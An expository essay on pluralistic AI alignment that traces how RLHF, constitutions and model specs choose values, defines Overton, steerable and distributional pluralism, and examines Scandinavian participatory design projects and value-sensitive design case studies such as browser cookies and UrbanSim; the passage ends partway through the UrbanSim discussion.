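# Participatory Design and Value-Sensitive Design in Pluralistic AI Alignment

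## Three arguments for participation, and what pluralistic alignment is

Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI systems serve people whose values differ, instead of fitting them to one averaged set of preferences. The field is a few years old, but some of its methods and much of its vocabulary come from two older traditions. Participatory design began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, where the people a computer system would affect helped design it. Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing value-sensitive design in the 1990s as a method for accounting for human values throughout the design of a technology, including the values of people who never use it.

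The Scandinavian designers worked on systems for known settings, such as page make-up at a newspaper or nurses' daily work on a hospital ward, whereas developers build general-purpose models for an open-ended range of tasks. A few companies build the most capable of these, the frontier models, for users all over the world. Advocates have defended participation on grounds of justice, power and knowledge, and each defence rests on assumptions about the system and the people around it. Whether those assumptions hold for a frontier model depends partly on how it gets its behaviour.

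### Where a developer chooses values

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a general-purpose model in stages. They first collect and filter an enormous amount of material from across the internet. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples and adjust the strengths of its internal connections when it makes mistakes. For a language model, the basic task is to predict the next word. Post-training then turns this base model into something people can use. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's outputs, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people will prefer. Further training then pushes the original model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

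Somebody chooses values at every stage, if only by deciding which web pages are too harmful to keep. The choice is easiest to see in RLHF. OpenAI's researchers described it openly in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and selected them partly for how often they agreed with the researchers on a trial task. The contractors still agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. To save money, the researchers had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each, so most of the data could not record disagreement. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, most of whom the company had admitted from a waiting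 list that began with its own employees.

"Human preferences" therefore meant the judgements of a few dozen contractors, who applied the researchers' rules to the customers' requests. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of values. A small number of people had changed how the model behaved for everyone who used it, and the researchers reported that the fine-tuning runs took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3, the underlying model.

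Developers now put more of the choice in writing. A constitution is a written set of principles that a developer uses to train or steer a model's behaviour. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and treats it as "the final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave. Claude models use the text to produce training data, including sample conversations and rankings of possible responses. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked the responses, so the wording of one document can now partly replace a great many individual ratings. Anthropic wrote the document itself, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models.

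OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the updates, many of which began as public feedback. OpenAI doesn't expect smarter models to make such a document unnecessary, because "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in matters of ethics. An outsider who wants to affect a model's values could therefore try to influence several things, including the training data, the raters, the raters' instructions and the written principles.

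### Three forms of pluralism

Ordinary RLHF handles disagreement badly because it treats minority views as if they were noise. Suppose 80 raters in 100 prefer one answer to a contested question and 20 prefer another. The reward model learns to score the majority's answer higher, and training the language model towards high scores pushes it to give that answer nearly every time, rather than 80 times in 100.

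*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons for wanting pluralism that range from customisation to political principle, and defines three ways a model could be more pluralistic. In its notation, $x$ is a question, $y$ an answer and $M$ the model. *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, illustrates all three with the question of whether the country should drastically reduce immigration.

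An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers together. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Let $R$ be the set of pairs $(x, y)$ in which $y$ is a reasonable answer to $x$, meaning that the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or that a significant part of the population would agree with it. The window for a question is then

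$$W(x) = \{\, y \in Y \mid (x, y) \in R \,\}$$

where $Y$ is the set of possible answers, and the model is Overton-pluralistic if $M(x) = W(x)$. Asked about immigration, it would lay out the case for deep cuts, the case against them and whatever other positions fall inside the window. A great deal hangs on $R$. If the developer draws it too widely, the model gives fringe claims a false balance with sound ones. Shetty and colleagues, in restating the definition, count an answer as reasonable only if a majority would agree with it. On a yes-or-no question that divides the public 80 to 20, that rule leaves one answer in the window, which defeats the purpose.

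A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whichever perspective someone selects. Let $A$ be a set of attributes, such as cultures, political positions or schools of philosophy. The model is steerable with respect to $A$ if, for every $a$ in $A$, the response $M(x, a)$ is consistent with $a$ or follows from it. For example, the model opposes the immigration cuts when asked to answer from the far left and supports them when asked to answer from the far right. Broad attributes are risky because a user who requests "the rural view" may well get a caricature of it.

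A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some reference population $G$ would:

$$P_M(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x)$$

If 80% of the population opposes the cuts and 20% supports them, the model answers "no" in 80 runs out of 100 and "yes" in 20. This is useful for piloting a survey or simulating a population, but it is an odd way to answer someone who wants advice, and it reproduces harmful opinions as often as people hold them. It can also conflict with the Overton form, in which the model presents every reasonable answer each time instead of sampling one in proportion to its support.

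Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether post-training moves models away from the distributional ideal. They gave multiple-choice opinion questions to pretrained models from three families (LLaMA, Gemma and GPT-3) and to post-trained versions of the same models, then compared the answers with those of a national public. They used Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they diverge. For example, the distance between the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 and the American public was 0.37 before post-training and 0.53 after it. By comparison, they put the distance between the American and Japanese publics at 0.26. Post-training increased the distance in nearly every comparison. The exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, where they doubted that the two versions were a clean before-and-after pair. These models are old, and picking from a list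 of options is a poor substitute for conversation, so the result is better evidence about that generation of training methods than about current frontier models.

To apply these definitions, someone has to decide what belongs in $R$, which perspectives belong in $A$ and whose answers make up $G$. Sorensen and colleagues deliberately leave those decisions open, and ask who the target population would even be for a product like ChatGPT. Participation is one proposed way to make these decisions. It needs an argument because a developer could also rely on opinion polls, moral philosophy or its own judgement.

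### The arguments and their conditions

*User Participation and Democracy* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1995) listed three reasons people usually gave for involving users in the design of computer systems: it improves the knowledge that goes into the system, it gives users realistic expectations and lowers their resistance, and it respects their right to take part in decisions likely to affect their work. Lower resistance can be set aside, since a pleasant workshop that changes nothing may achieve it. The appeal to a right combines two ideas worth separating, one about who a decision affects and one about who controls it.

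The justice argument concerns the effects:

1. People ought to have a say in decisions that substantially affect their lives, above all when those decisions are likely to harm them.
2. Designing this system means making decisions that will substantially affect certain people.
3. So those people ought to have a say in its design.

This argument applies even if participation does not improve the product. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, call this kind of motive normative, as opposed to the instrumental motive of getting better results. The argument does require that someone can identify the affected people. They include direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders, whom it affects without their using it. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*,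 give the example of a model that helps physicians take clinical notes. Patients never use the model, but it affects them, as well as families, insurers and hospital administrators. Ziems and colleagues admit that listing every indirect stakeholder can look intractable. They advise beginning with the people who have little voice in design decisions and those whom the system is most likely to harm.

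The power argument concerns control:

1. Some people control a system, while others have to live with it and lack control.
2. That imbalance ought to shrink.
3. Taking part in design moves control towards the people who lack it.
4. So they ought to take part.

The third premise is the weak point. Bjerknes and Bratteteig distinguish participation, or users' involvement in development work, from influence, or their power to make design decisions. People can be heavily involved without having any influence, as is usually the case in consultation, where they give input and someone else decides what to do with it. Arnstein, whom *Human participants in AI research* (2023) quotes on this point, called participation that redistributes no power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". The argument requires participants to have some power over decisions, whether through a vote, a veto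 or a contract, so that the developer cannot simply set their views aside. Participatory AI, the involvement of users or affected people in building, judging or governing machine-learning systems, often fails to meet this requirement. *The Right to AI* (2025) reviews nine such initiatives and observes that many projects prioritize sharing knowledge over sharing power.

The knowledge argument is the instrumental one:

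1. Whether a system turns out well depends on facts about the work, lives or values of the people around it.
2. Those people know some of these facts from experience, and designers cannot learn them otherwise.
3. A suitable procedure can bring that knowledge into the design.
4. So designers should involve them.

Bødker (1996), in *Creating Conditions for Participation*, notes that designers already accepted user participation as a way of learning about work, and argues that they should also attend to the conditions under which users take part. *Power to the People?* (2022) extends the point from workers to communities, whose lived experience contains local knowledge, and adds that participation puts a burden on everyone involved to learn enough to contribute. Participation therefore works as a way of learning only if participants have relevant experience and the procedure can capture it.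 Researchers use "elicitation" for any procedure that draws out values or preferences, and these procedures differ greatly in what they capture. For example, a nurse who clicks on the better of two rotas supplies one bit of information but doesn't give her reasons.

People in the Scandinavian workplaces had little need to separate these arguments, because the same skilled workers bore the effects, lacked control and knew the job. *Scandinavian Design*, an essay on that tradition, accordingly treats democratic control and product quality as firmly linked. That link may not hold for a frontier model, so each argument needs its own test. An argument still applies if its condition holds for a frontier model. If the condition fails, participation may still be worth having, but its defenders need a different reason.

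The three arguments can call for different procedures even for a modest system, such as hospital software that schedules nurses' shifts and patients' operations. Under the justice argument, the hospital should find and hear from everyone the schedule affects, including patients whose operations it may postpone and cleaners whose hours follow the theatre list, starting with those who stand to lose most. Under the power argument, it should turn to the staff who work the shifts without controlling them, probably through their union, and sign an agreement that lets them block a change. Patients' relatives would have no obvious role in that process unless the hospital gave them a vote too. Under the knowledge argument, a handful of people might be enough. The best could be the senior nurse who has drawn up the rota by hand for years and knows which pairs of colleagues can't share a night shift,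 and the right procedure would be to sit beside her while she draws it up.

But the night staff might want to reduce the senior nurse's control over the rota more than anyone else's. Bjerknes and Bratteteig, who built systems with hospital nurses in the 1980s, concluded that even the users on a single ward are not a uniform group. If a hospital interviewed only the senior nurse, it could truthfully say that staff had helped design the software, even though the night staff would have no more say over their shifts than before.

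## Participatory design in Scandinavian workplaces, 1970–1994

Participatory design began with trade unions that had tried a more cooperative form of participation with employers and come to distrust it. In the 1960s the Norwegian trade-union federation (LO) and the employers' federation (NAF) jointly ran experiments in industrial democracy, meaning workers' influence over how their workplaces were run. *User Participation* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994) reports that LO wanted to give workers more power, while NAF wanted rationalisation and better organisation. The experiments followed the socio-technical approach, in which researchers redesign jobs and technology together and assume that employers and employees have a common interest in the result.

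The approach spread most widely in Sweden, where local managers controlled most of the experiments. Pelle Ehn, who later worked on two of the union projects, argues in *Scandinavian Design* that some of these experiments strengthened management. The employers' "new factories", such as Volvo's plant at Kalmar, organised production around semi-autonomous groups but did not change the vertical division of labour.

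Ehn and his colleagues rejected what they called the harmony view of organisations, according to which conflicts at work come from misunderstandings that good analysis can clear up. If an employer buys a planning system to control the pace of work, and the workers lose control of that pace, the two sides may understand each other but want different things. Researchers who try to stay neutral in such conflicts often help the stronger side without noticing, so Ehn and his colleagues deliberately sided with the unions. Ehn admitted that unions are hierarchical and that skilled and unskilled workers, or men and women, have different interests, but he thought no other organisation could advance the workers' cause in practice.

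### The metalworkers and the technology agreements

The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided at its 1970 annual meeting to start its own research on computers. The project ran from January 1971 until shortly before the summer of 1973. Its best-known researcher was Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had helped create SIMULA, the first object-oriented programming language.

The original plan was a conventional study in which two researchers and two union officials would examine a few computer-based planning systems, survey the union's goals and draw up demands, with local unions at four workplaces as reference groups. It didn't work because union members could not apply the findings in their day-to-day activities. Ehn blames the research model, which the project had borrowed from managers and their consultants. Managers had discussed planning and control for decades and knew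 what they wanted from such a study, but the unions had no settled goals for the researchers to serve.

So the project reversed the roles, with the local unions choosing the problems and the researchers helping them. Groups of union members met for two or three hours at least twice a week and did homework in between. They always started from a difficulty that everyone on the shop floor knew, and learned about planning and data processing as needed. One group evaluated a production information system that the company was still developing, and another drew up proposals for reorganising a main assembly line.

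The most tangible result was a new kind of contract, the "data agreement". The first local one dates from the beginning of 1974, and LO and NAF concluded a national one in April 1975. Management now had to inform shop stewards, the workers' elected representatives, about computer systems early enough for them to comment before decisions took effect. It had to use language that non-specialists could understand and give the stewards access to all the documentation on hardware and software. Workers could also elect "data shop stewards" to deal with such questions. Under LO and N.A.F.'s *Basic Agreement of 1978* (1978), these stewards were additional to the normal quota, and employers compensated stewards for earnings lost while attending negotiations during working hours.

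The national agreement gave unions a right to information and a hearing, which an individual employer could no longer withdraw, but it did not let them forbid a system. Such agreements spread quickly. The newspaper Press reported in *Agreements on new technology ‘still few’* (1980) that Nygaard told a seminar in New Zealand they covered 90% of Norwegian workplaces. Nygaard was the agreements' leading advocate, and his figure may describe only workplaces with a union, since *Bargaining and Participation in Norway* puts the unorganised share at 46% in 1977. The agreements also lasted. The *Basic Agreement LO–NHO 2018–2021*, between LO and NAF's successor, NHO, still has a general agreement on computerised systems among its supplements, and LO and Virke's *Hovedavtalen LO–Virke 2022–2025* (2023) also contains one.

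The metalworkers' project also produced textbooks and vocational courses. DUE, a Danish project that ran from 1977 to 1980, put much of its effort into such training. Bødker reports that it offered a one-week course to up to 500 union members a year for about 13 years, and that members spent a major part of each course planning what their local unions would do next.

### The repair shop at Örebro

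In the Swedish DEMOS project (1975–79), computer scientists, sociologists, economists and engineers worked with unions at a newspaper, a metal factory, a department store and a locomotive repair shop in Örebro. Ehn's account of the repair shop shows the conflict view in practice.

In 1974 the State Railways told the union that it would introduce a computer-based planning system called ISA-KLAR. Management set up project groups to prepare for it, each with at least one union representative. The groups interviewed workers about how they did their jobs, split the jobs into small steps and combined the results with work measurements from several large companies. The system could then generate instructions, for example to fetch two tools, go to the carriage, crawl into position and remove the cotter pin.

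The union took part but had almost no influence. Management and its consultants went on developing ISA-KLAR under cover of technical discussions, and how the shop would plan its work in future never reached the agenda. In March 1976 the union set up its own investigation, with 14 participants. It asked the DEMOS researchers only to check the times that ISA-KLAR would allot to each task. In discussion, the union and the researchers came to agree that the timings mattered much less than the prospect of deskilled work. The investigation also found that poor planning caused major problems and that workers lost too much time searching for tools and spare parts. The union wanted management to solve those problems before anyone discussed computerised time measurement.

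With support from the national union, the local union demanded a halt to ISA-KLAR until union and management had agreed on its design and use. Management officially accepted and appointed new planning groups, in which the repair workers did most of the design work. They proposed that every worker should learn every task and that teams should plan their own work. A technical specialist checked the proposals and made only minor adjustments. In May 1978 the union used this experience to draw up general demands for future projects. These included union approval of the design methods, as well as resources for an independent investigation, with the cost counted as part of the employer's investment.

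The DEMOS researchers did not themselves evaluate the long-term results. Ehn relies on a 1988 report, which found a real dialogue between union and management at Örebro. The report also found that a new managing director's ideas about efficiency largely matched the union's, so it is hard to know how much the agreement would have achieved on its own.

### The employer's last word

Sweden's codetermination act took effect in January 1977, in the middle of the Örebro investigation. It modified a 1906 bargain in which, as Julén Votinius explains in *Employment Representation at the Enterprise*, unions accepted employers' right to direct work and to hire and fire freely, and employers accepted workers' right to organise. Prime Minister Olof Palme described the new act as the greatest reform in Swedish society since universal suffrage.

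Under the Government of Sweden's *Employment (Co-Determination in the Workplace) Act* (1976), an employer must open negotiations with the union before deciding on significant changes to its activities or to its members' working conditions. The union can demand negotiations on other decisions that concern a member, and it can examine the company's accounts and other documents as far as needed to protect its members' common interests. If local talks fail, a national union can take over. If those talks fail too, the employer decides. Julén Votinius notes that the employer has no legal duty to take adequate account of the union's view. But ignoring that view completely may be evidence that the employer made the decision before the talks, which would break the law.

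The act also lets an employer and a union share control by signing a codetermination agreement, which hands certain decisions to employee representatives or to a joint body. If they later disagree about what the agreement means, the union's interpretation applies until they settle the dispute. But the employer has to agree to sign, and private industry had no central agreement until 1982. By then, in Ehn's judgement, the unions' campaign had largely faded out. The act had given union members information, a hearing and some power to delay decisions, but he reports considerable disappointment among those who had expected it to bring democracy to work.

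In 1977, Bjørn-Andersen, a socio-technical researcher at Copenhagen Business School, and Hedberg published three reasons for user participation that Bjerknes and Bratteteig later took up: better knowledge, realistic expectations with less resistance, and workplace democracy. An employer who wanted better systems and fewer complaints could accept the first two without giving up any control. At Örebro, the aim of reducing resistance conflicted with the aim of democracy. The repair workers opposed ISA-KLAR more firmly after investigating it themselves, and their opposition gained them more influence than two years in management's project groups had.

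### UTOPIA and the cardboard laser printer

By 1980 the researchers had found that unions could bargain over how an employer used a system, but were limited to the systems that vendors offered. The research programme for their next project, quoted in *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2011), described existing technology as increasingly "an insurmountable barrier" to the unions' demands for meaningful work. The researchers concluded that unions should develop technology of their own.

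The UTOPIA project, named with a Scandinavian acronym for training, technology and products from a quality-of-work perspective, began in 1981 and ended between 1984 and 1986, depending on which activities one counts. About fifteen people took part, including graphic workers from the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and researchers from Stockholm and Aarhus. They focused on image processing and page make-up, the craft of arranging text, headlines and pictures on a newspaper page.

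The researchers started with interviews and diagrams of how information flows through a workplace, the usual tools of systems design, but these were too abstract for the graphic workers to use. The project improved sharply when the researchers set up a laboratory where the workers could make up pages on imitation equipment, a method they called design-by-doing. In *Co-operative Design*, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues list props such as wooden computer mice, paper menus and sequences of colour slides that stood in for changing screens.

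One mock-up was an empty cardboard box with "desktop laser printer" written on it. In 1982 such printers existed only in advanced research laboratories, and the typographers had never heard of them. But the box reminded them of the proof machine they had used in the days of lead type, so they could imagine what a modern version would do for their work. A typographer sitting at a mock-up of a workstation could tell the designers that the screen ought to show a full page spread. He could also crop a picture to show them what he meant by cropping. The designers told him things he could not have known, such as that large high-resolution screens were still very expensive.

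Ehn used Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy to explain why this worked. Wittgenstein asked his readers to compare knowing how high Mont Blanc is, how people use the word "game" and how a clarinet sounds. Anyone who knows the height of Mont Blanc can state it, but most people use the word "game" correctly without being able to define it, and someone who knows how a clarinet sounds may be unable to describe it.

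The typographers could put only some of their knowledge into words. They could tell the designers which piece of text to place first and where to put it, but they had to demonstrate how to handle the knife they used for cutting and placing text. They also could not define a good layout, although they could point to good and bad examples. A specification based only on interviews would record the order of the steps and miss the rest, and Ehn found it hard to see how anyone could design a useful page make-up system that way.

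Wittgenstein used the term "language game" for an activity in which words get their meaning from a shared practice. According to Ehn, typographers and systems designers have different language games, and a design project has to create one in which both can take part. A mock-up helps because working with it is similar enough to typographers' ordinary work that they can use their skills. The two groups do not have to understand the exercise in the same way, just as the children in Wittgenstein's example can learn to play at trains from other children without knowing anything about trains.

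In *News from Nowhere*, Stewart-Halevy finds it paradoxical that designers sought people's participation to do away with indirect representation, then produced many representations for them to participate with, such as mock-ups, questionnaires and games. Ehn's theory offers the reply that the cardboard printer was useless as a picture of a printer but served to bring the typographers' own experience to mind.

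Ehn claims that practical understanding defies formal description altogether, but the evidence supports a more modest claim. The UTOPIA researchers found that interviews and flow diagrams failed to draw this understanding out of a few typographers. The project also can't isolate the effect of the mock-ups, because the researchers also began visiting plants and trade shows with the workers and spent considerably more time learning from them. Even so, this is good evidence for the knowledge argument, since competent designers tried the less laborious methods and these left out things they needed. Ehn acknowledges that building on traditional skill may get in the way of really revolutionary designs, and that most users in the union projects found design work boring, sometimes to the point of giving up.

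### What became of TIPS

Accounts differ on how much the resulting system, TIPS (Text and Image Processing System), was used. In *Participatory Design*, Kuhn and Winograd (1996) write that UTOPIA produced a working system, which several newspapers tested before it eventually went to a company that developed image-processing systems. According to Bjerknes and Bratteteig, the application was "never taken into use". Bødker and colleagues, who were members of UTOPIA, describe a pilot tool "built and used" at the Stockholm newspaper *Aftonbladet*.

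Separating the pilot from the finished product resolves most of the disagreement. UTOPIA wrote a requirements specification for a system that Liber, a state-owned publisher and computer supplier, was developing. Several newspapers received Liber's pilot version for testing, and *Aftonbladet* used the image-processing part in production. Liber ran short of capital before it could complete a commercial product, and sold the rights to a company interested mainly in image processing. The description "never taken into use" is therefore right about the finished product but too strong for the pilot. Kuhn and Winograd, meanwhile, credit UTOPIA with a system that Liber built.

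The project had effects that did not depend on TIPS. In 1983 it published its requirements as guidelines on what workers should ask of new technology, and unions used them in bargaining. All of the union's roughly 50,000 members received the final issue of the project's newsletter. Lundin cites an observer who noted in 1990 that graphic workers had kept their occupations considerably more often in Sweden than in Britain or the United States. UTOPIA may have helped a little, but Swedish unions were powerful anyway, and the comparison cannot separate the two influences.

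### The typists and the turn from politics to ethics

UTOPIA's partners were graphic workers, but newspapers also employed perforator typists, women who retyped on computers what journalists had written on typewriters. Their work would become unnecessary once journalists had their own computers. In 1983, two researchers argued in UTOPIA's own report series that the typists could benefit from the new technology by taking over some of the graphic workers' tasks. Bjerknes and Bratteteig found it difficult to spot any effect of this idea in the concrete work agreements. They concluded that UTOPIA had continued the history of the guilds and supported graphic workers "at the expense of women and unskilled men".

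This criticism bears directly on the power argument. The researchers had resolved to side with the weaker party, but a typographer has less power than his employer and more than a typist. A project that gives him control over the new machines can narrow the gap with his employer while widening the gap with the typist. Ehn had seen part of the problem. He writes that new technology sets off disputes between professional groups over who gets which work, and he feared that the unions' failure to cooperate might defeat UTOPIA even if the newspaper owners did not.

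Bjerknes and Bratteteig were equally critical of their own project, Florence, which ran from 1984 to 1987. According to the obituary *In memory of Kristen Nygaard* (2002), Nygaard initiated it after his work with the metalworkers. The researchers chose nurses because most of them were women, they worked alongside other professions, and they did not work in industrial production. The project built two prototypes and a pilot system based on the nurses' professional language and skills, and the hospital kept using the pilot after the project formally ended. Although doctors and nursing assistants sat in the project group, Bjerknes and Bratteteig judged that Florence had taken one profession's side and assumed harmony among the workers. The system would have been more useful if it had worked with the hospital's other computer systems, but a project built around the local needs of one profession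 had no way to settle relations between groups.

Bjerknes and Bratteteig's broader complaint was that the field had moved from politics to ethics. In the 1970s, researchers tried to change institutions through laws, national agreements and negotiating procedures. From the mid-1980s, they concentrated on techniques for working well with a particular group of users, and left democracy to the conscience of the individual system developer, who had no professional organisation for support when conflicts arose. Even an excellent series of workshops could change nothing for users, because the organisation had never committed to adopting the design. Bjerknes and Bratteteig wanted to combine local design work with a strategy for changing institutions. Their model was the metalworkers' project, in which experience at four workplaces had fed into a national agreement.

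However, they did not want a simple return to the 1970s. They thought the union projects had differed less from socio-technical ones in practice than both sides claimed, because every project inside an organisation had needed some cooperation from management. Bødker agreed that unions had lost much of their importance as allies, but denied that this was a reason to reject everything the early projects stood for. Few disputed the drift away from politics. Looking back in 2000, Bødker and colleagues wrote that "we have become more of designers than of politicians".

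### What the projects had to work with

Kuhn and Winograd describe four scales, proposed by Tom Erickson of Apple in 1994, for measuring users' participation: how directly they deal with the designers, how long they stay involved, how much of the system they consider and how much control they have over design decisions. They put the original Scandinavian projects at the high end of all four. The rating for control is generous, because Swedish employers kept the final decision and Liber's finances determined what happened to TIPS. The other three ratings seem right, and the projects achieved that level of participation largely because of circumstances the researchers had not created.

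The Scandinavian projects dealt with known workplaces. The repair workers at Örebro could walk around the shop that ISA-KLAR was going to change, and the staff list was a starting point for identifying whom the system would affect. Workers also had an organisation that could represent them. Under the Norwegian agreement of 1978, members elected stewards, preferably people with at least two years at the company, who could make commitments on behalf of the whole workforce. Workers had bargaining rights and the support of a national union, so an employer who disliked their conclusions still had to negotiate.

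The projects also had time, with the Örebro investigation and its follow-up taking more than two years and UTOPIA at least three. In Sweden, much of the money came through the Center for Working Life, a state research institute funded by a wage tax on all employers. Ehn thought UTOPIA's working conditions were utopian, because ordinary companies did not bring skilled workers, union staff and researchers together for years to design tools in the users' interest.

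The position weakened quickly in Bødker's next project, which lacked some of these supports. From 1990 her team worked with managers and staff at the Aarhus branch of the Danish labour inspectorate, building prototypes and writing a technology proposal on the branch's behalf. Then headquarters decided to buy standard PCs, and the researchers considered abandoning the project. They stayed on in a role closer to that of consultants and were still advising the branch in 1992, but they met a backlash after a new manager arrived from outside who did not share the trust they had built up. Bødker observed that users elsewhere often joined design projects without backing from their colleagues and could not even call a meeting during working hours. Management made the final decision and could present what these users had said as the opinion of "the users".

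## Value-sensitive design and the dispute over universal values, 1992–2012

Participatory designers in Scandinavia worked with people who could take part in the design process in person. The founders of value-sensitive design also worried about people who would never take part, because a designer's technical choices affect what users can do and what others can do to people who never use the system.

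Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, trace the method to a 1992 paper by Batya Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn on human agency and responsible system design. Friedman named it in a 1996 article, and in 1999 she and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where they set up a laboratory. The two traditions were in contact by 2000, when Tone Bratteteig attended a workshop on value-sensitive design. She had complained that participatory design was leaving democracy to the conscience of the individual developer, and the new method at least gives that developer a procedure to follow.

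### Three kinds of investigation

Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006), define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life. This definition includes morning tea as well as justice, but they concentrate on values with moral import, such as fairness and human welfare. In their method, designers move back and forth between conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, using the findings of each to correct the others.

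In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the system will affect and which values are at stake, and define those values with the help of philosophy. These definitions affect what designers need to work on. An American advisory board had called a system trustworthy if it performed as expected, and engineers who accept that definition will work on qualities such as reliability and security. Friedman and colleagues had defined trust as a relationship between people, in which one person believes that another, who could harm them, won't. Designers who start from that definition also have to help users judge the goodwill of the people they deal with through the system.

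In an empirical investigation, designers study how people understand a value, how they rank it against other values, and whether they act as they say they do. They can use any method, from interviews to heart-rate monitors.

In a technical investigation, they study the technology itself, either to see how existing features help or hinder a value or to build new features that support it. For example, a video link between offices can blur the picture to protect a worker's privacy, or keep it sharp so that colleagues can see exactly who is there. Friedman and colleagues think such properties make a technology better suited to some values than to others, but don't determine how people will use it. A screwdriver, similarly, can be used to dig up weeds as well as to turn screws, but it works poorly as a ladle.

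Their practical advice runs roughly as follows:

1. Start with a value, a technology or a context of use, whichever is most central to the work.
2. List the direct and indirect stakeholders.
3. List the benefits and harms for each group.
4. Name the value that lies behind each benefit or harm.
5. Define the most important values, using existing literature.
6. Look for conflicts between them.

A study by Kahn, Friedman and colleagues illustrates the steps. They tested whether a large screen showing live video of a public plaza could stand in for an office window. The office workers stood to gain a better mood and relief from stress, which the researchers connected with the values of psychological welfare and creativity. The people crossing the plaza stood to lose privacy, because strangers could now watch them. The researchers surveyed 750 people in the plaza and interviewed 30. More women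 than men were concerned about the cameras, regardless of whether one person or millions would see the video.

Designers should usually treat a conflict like this as a constraint on the design, and look for a version that respects both values before deciding whose interest gives way. For instance, a designer might try a camera angle that shows the fountain and sky but not people's faces. Friedman and colleagues concede that some designs support one value only by hindering another. They recommend a good deal of discussion among stakeholders in such cases, but don't say who decides if the discussion fails.

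### Whom to count

The method requires designers to consider indirect stakeholders as well as direct ones, because designers often ignore them. Designers of computerised medical records, for example, often paid too little attention to patients' privacy. One person can belong to both groups, like an urban planner who runs a traffic model and lives in the city. The distinction has little to do with power, since a worker on an assembly line may use a system all day without controlling it. Friedman and colleagues refer designers to participatory design for that problem.

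The category of indirect stakeholders has no natural boundary. Friedman and colleagues remark that some designs probably make "every human … an indirect stakeholder of some sort". As a rule of thumb, they prioritize indirect stakeholders whom the system affects strongly, or large groups whom it affects somewhat.

Borning, Friedman and Kahn had encountered this problem in practice in *Designing for Human Values in an Urban Simulation System* (2004). Decisions about land use and transport change a region's greenhouse gas emissions, so everyone on Earth and every future generation has a stake in them. People on low-lying coasts have more at stake than people in the mountains. The researchers concluded that designers have to limit which stakeholders they consider, for pragmatic reasons.

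The rule is sensible, but it doesn't tell a designer how to compare a small group that suffers badly with millions who suffer slightly. It also requires designers to know how strongly a system affects people, which they may learn only by asking those people. Repeating the investigations helps, since a survey can correct the designers' first guess, but nobody will survey a group that the first guess left out.

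### Cookies and informed consent

An early test of the method concerned cookies, the small files that a website uses to recognise a returning browser. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59% of the sites that collected personal information neither told users nor asked for their consent. In a Harris poll the same year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask for consent. Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues started from the value of informed consent and worked out what a browser must do to support it.

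They drew on sources such as the Belmont Report, a statement of principles for protecting human research subjects, and arrived at five criteria:

- *Disclosure*: the person receives accurate information about the benefits and harms to expect.
- *Comprehension*: the person interprets that information correctly.
- *Voluntariness*: nobody controls or coerces the decision.
- *Competence*: the person has the mental, emotional and physical capacity to consent.
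- *Agreement*: the person has a clear opportunity to accept or decline, and can withdraw later.

The team then used these criteria to examine how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer handled cookies from 1995 to 1999. The browsers had improved, for instance by making cookies more visible, but they still gave users no information about the harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring. They also still accepted all cookies by default, so novices unknowingly agreed to all of them. Internet Explorer users who wanted to refuse third-party cookies had to decline them one at a time.

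Next, the team modified Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser. Whenever a site set a cookie, a coloured entry appeared in a sidebar, red for third-party cookies and green for the rest. Users could ignore the entry or click it to manage that cookie. Early versions supported consent but made the browser harder to use, and the team's evaluations led it to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. People who face many trivial requests may be numb by the time an important one arrives, or may start answering without thinking.

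Evidence about users changed a definition that the designers had taken from research ethics. Friedman and colleagues call the project a proof of concept, and they give no figures for how much better users understood their choices. The designers used the evaluations only to refine informed consent, which they had already chosen as the value to support.

### UrbanSim's two tiers of values

Unlike the cookies team, the team behind UrbanSim could not concentrate on one value. UrbanSim simulates how a city region will develop over twenty years or more. Planners use it to compare packages of policies, which might include a new rail line or a limit on urban growth, and the people affected disagree about what matters. Some want walkable neighbourhoods or affordable housing, while others want room for business, short commutes, property rights or minimal government.

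The designers responded by separating the values they committed themselves to from those held by stakeholders. They called the first kind explicitly supported values, and these were fairness, accountability and democracy. Fairness meant that the simulation should not discriminate against any group or favour one mode of transport or policy. Accountability meant that people should be able to check whether the simulation reflected their values and to judge how far to believe it. Democracy meant supporting public debate about planning, so the designers concluded that the simulation should not favour or rule out any set of stakeholder values in advance, and they left those values unranked.

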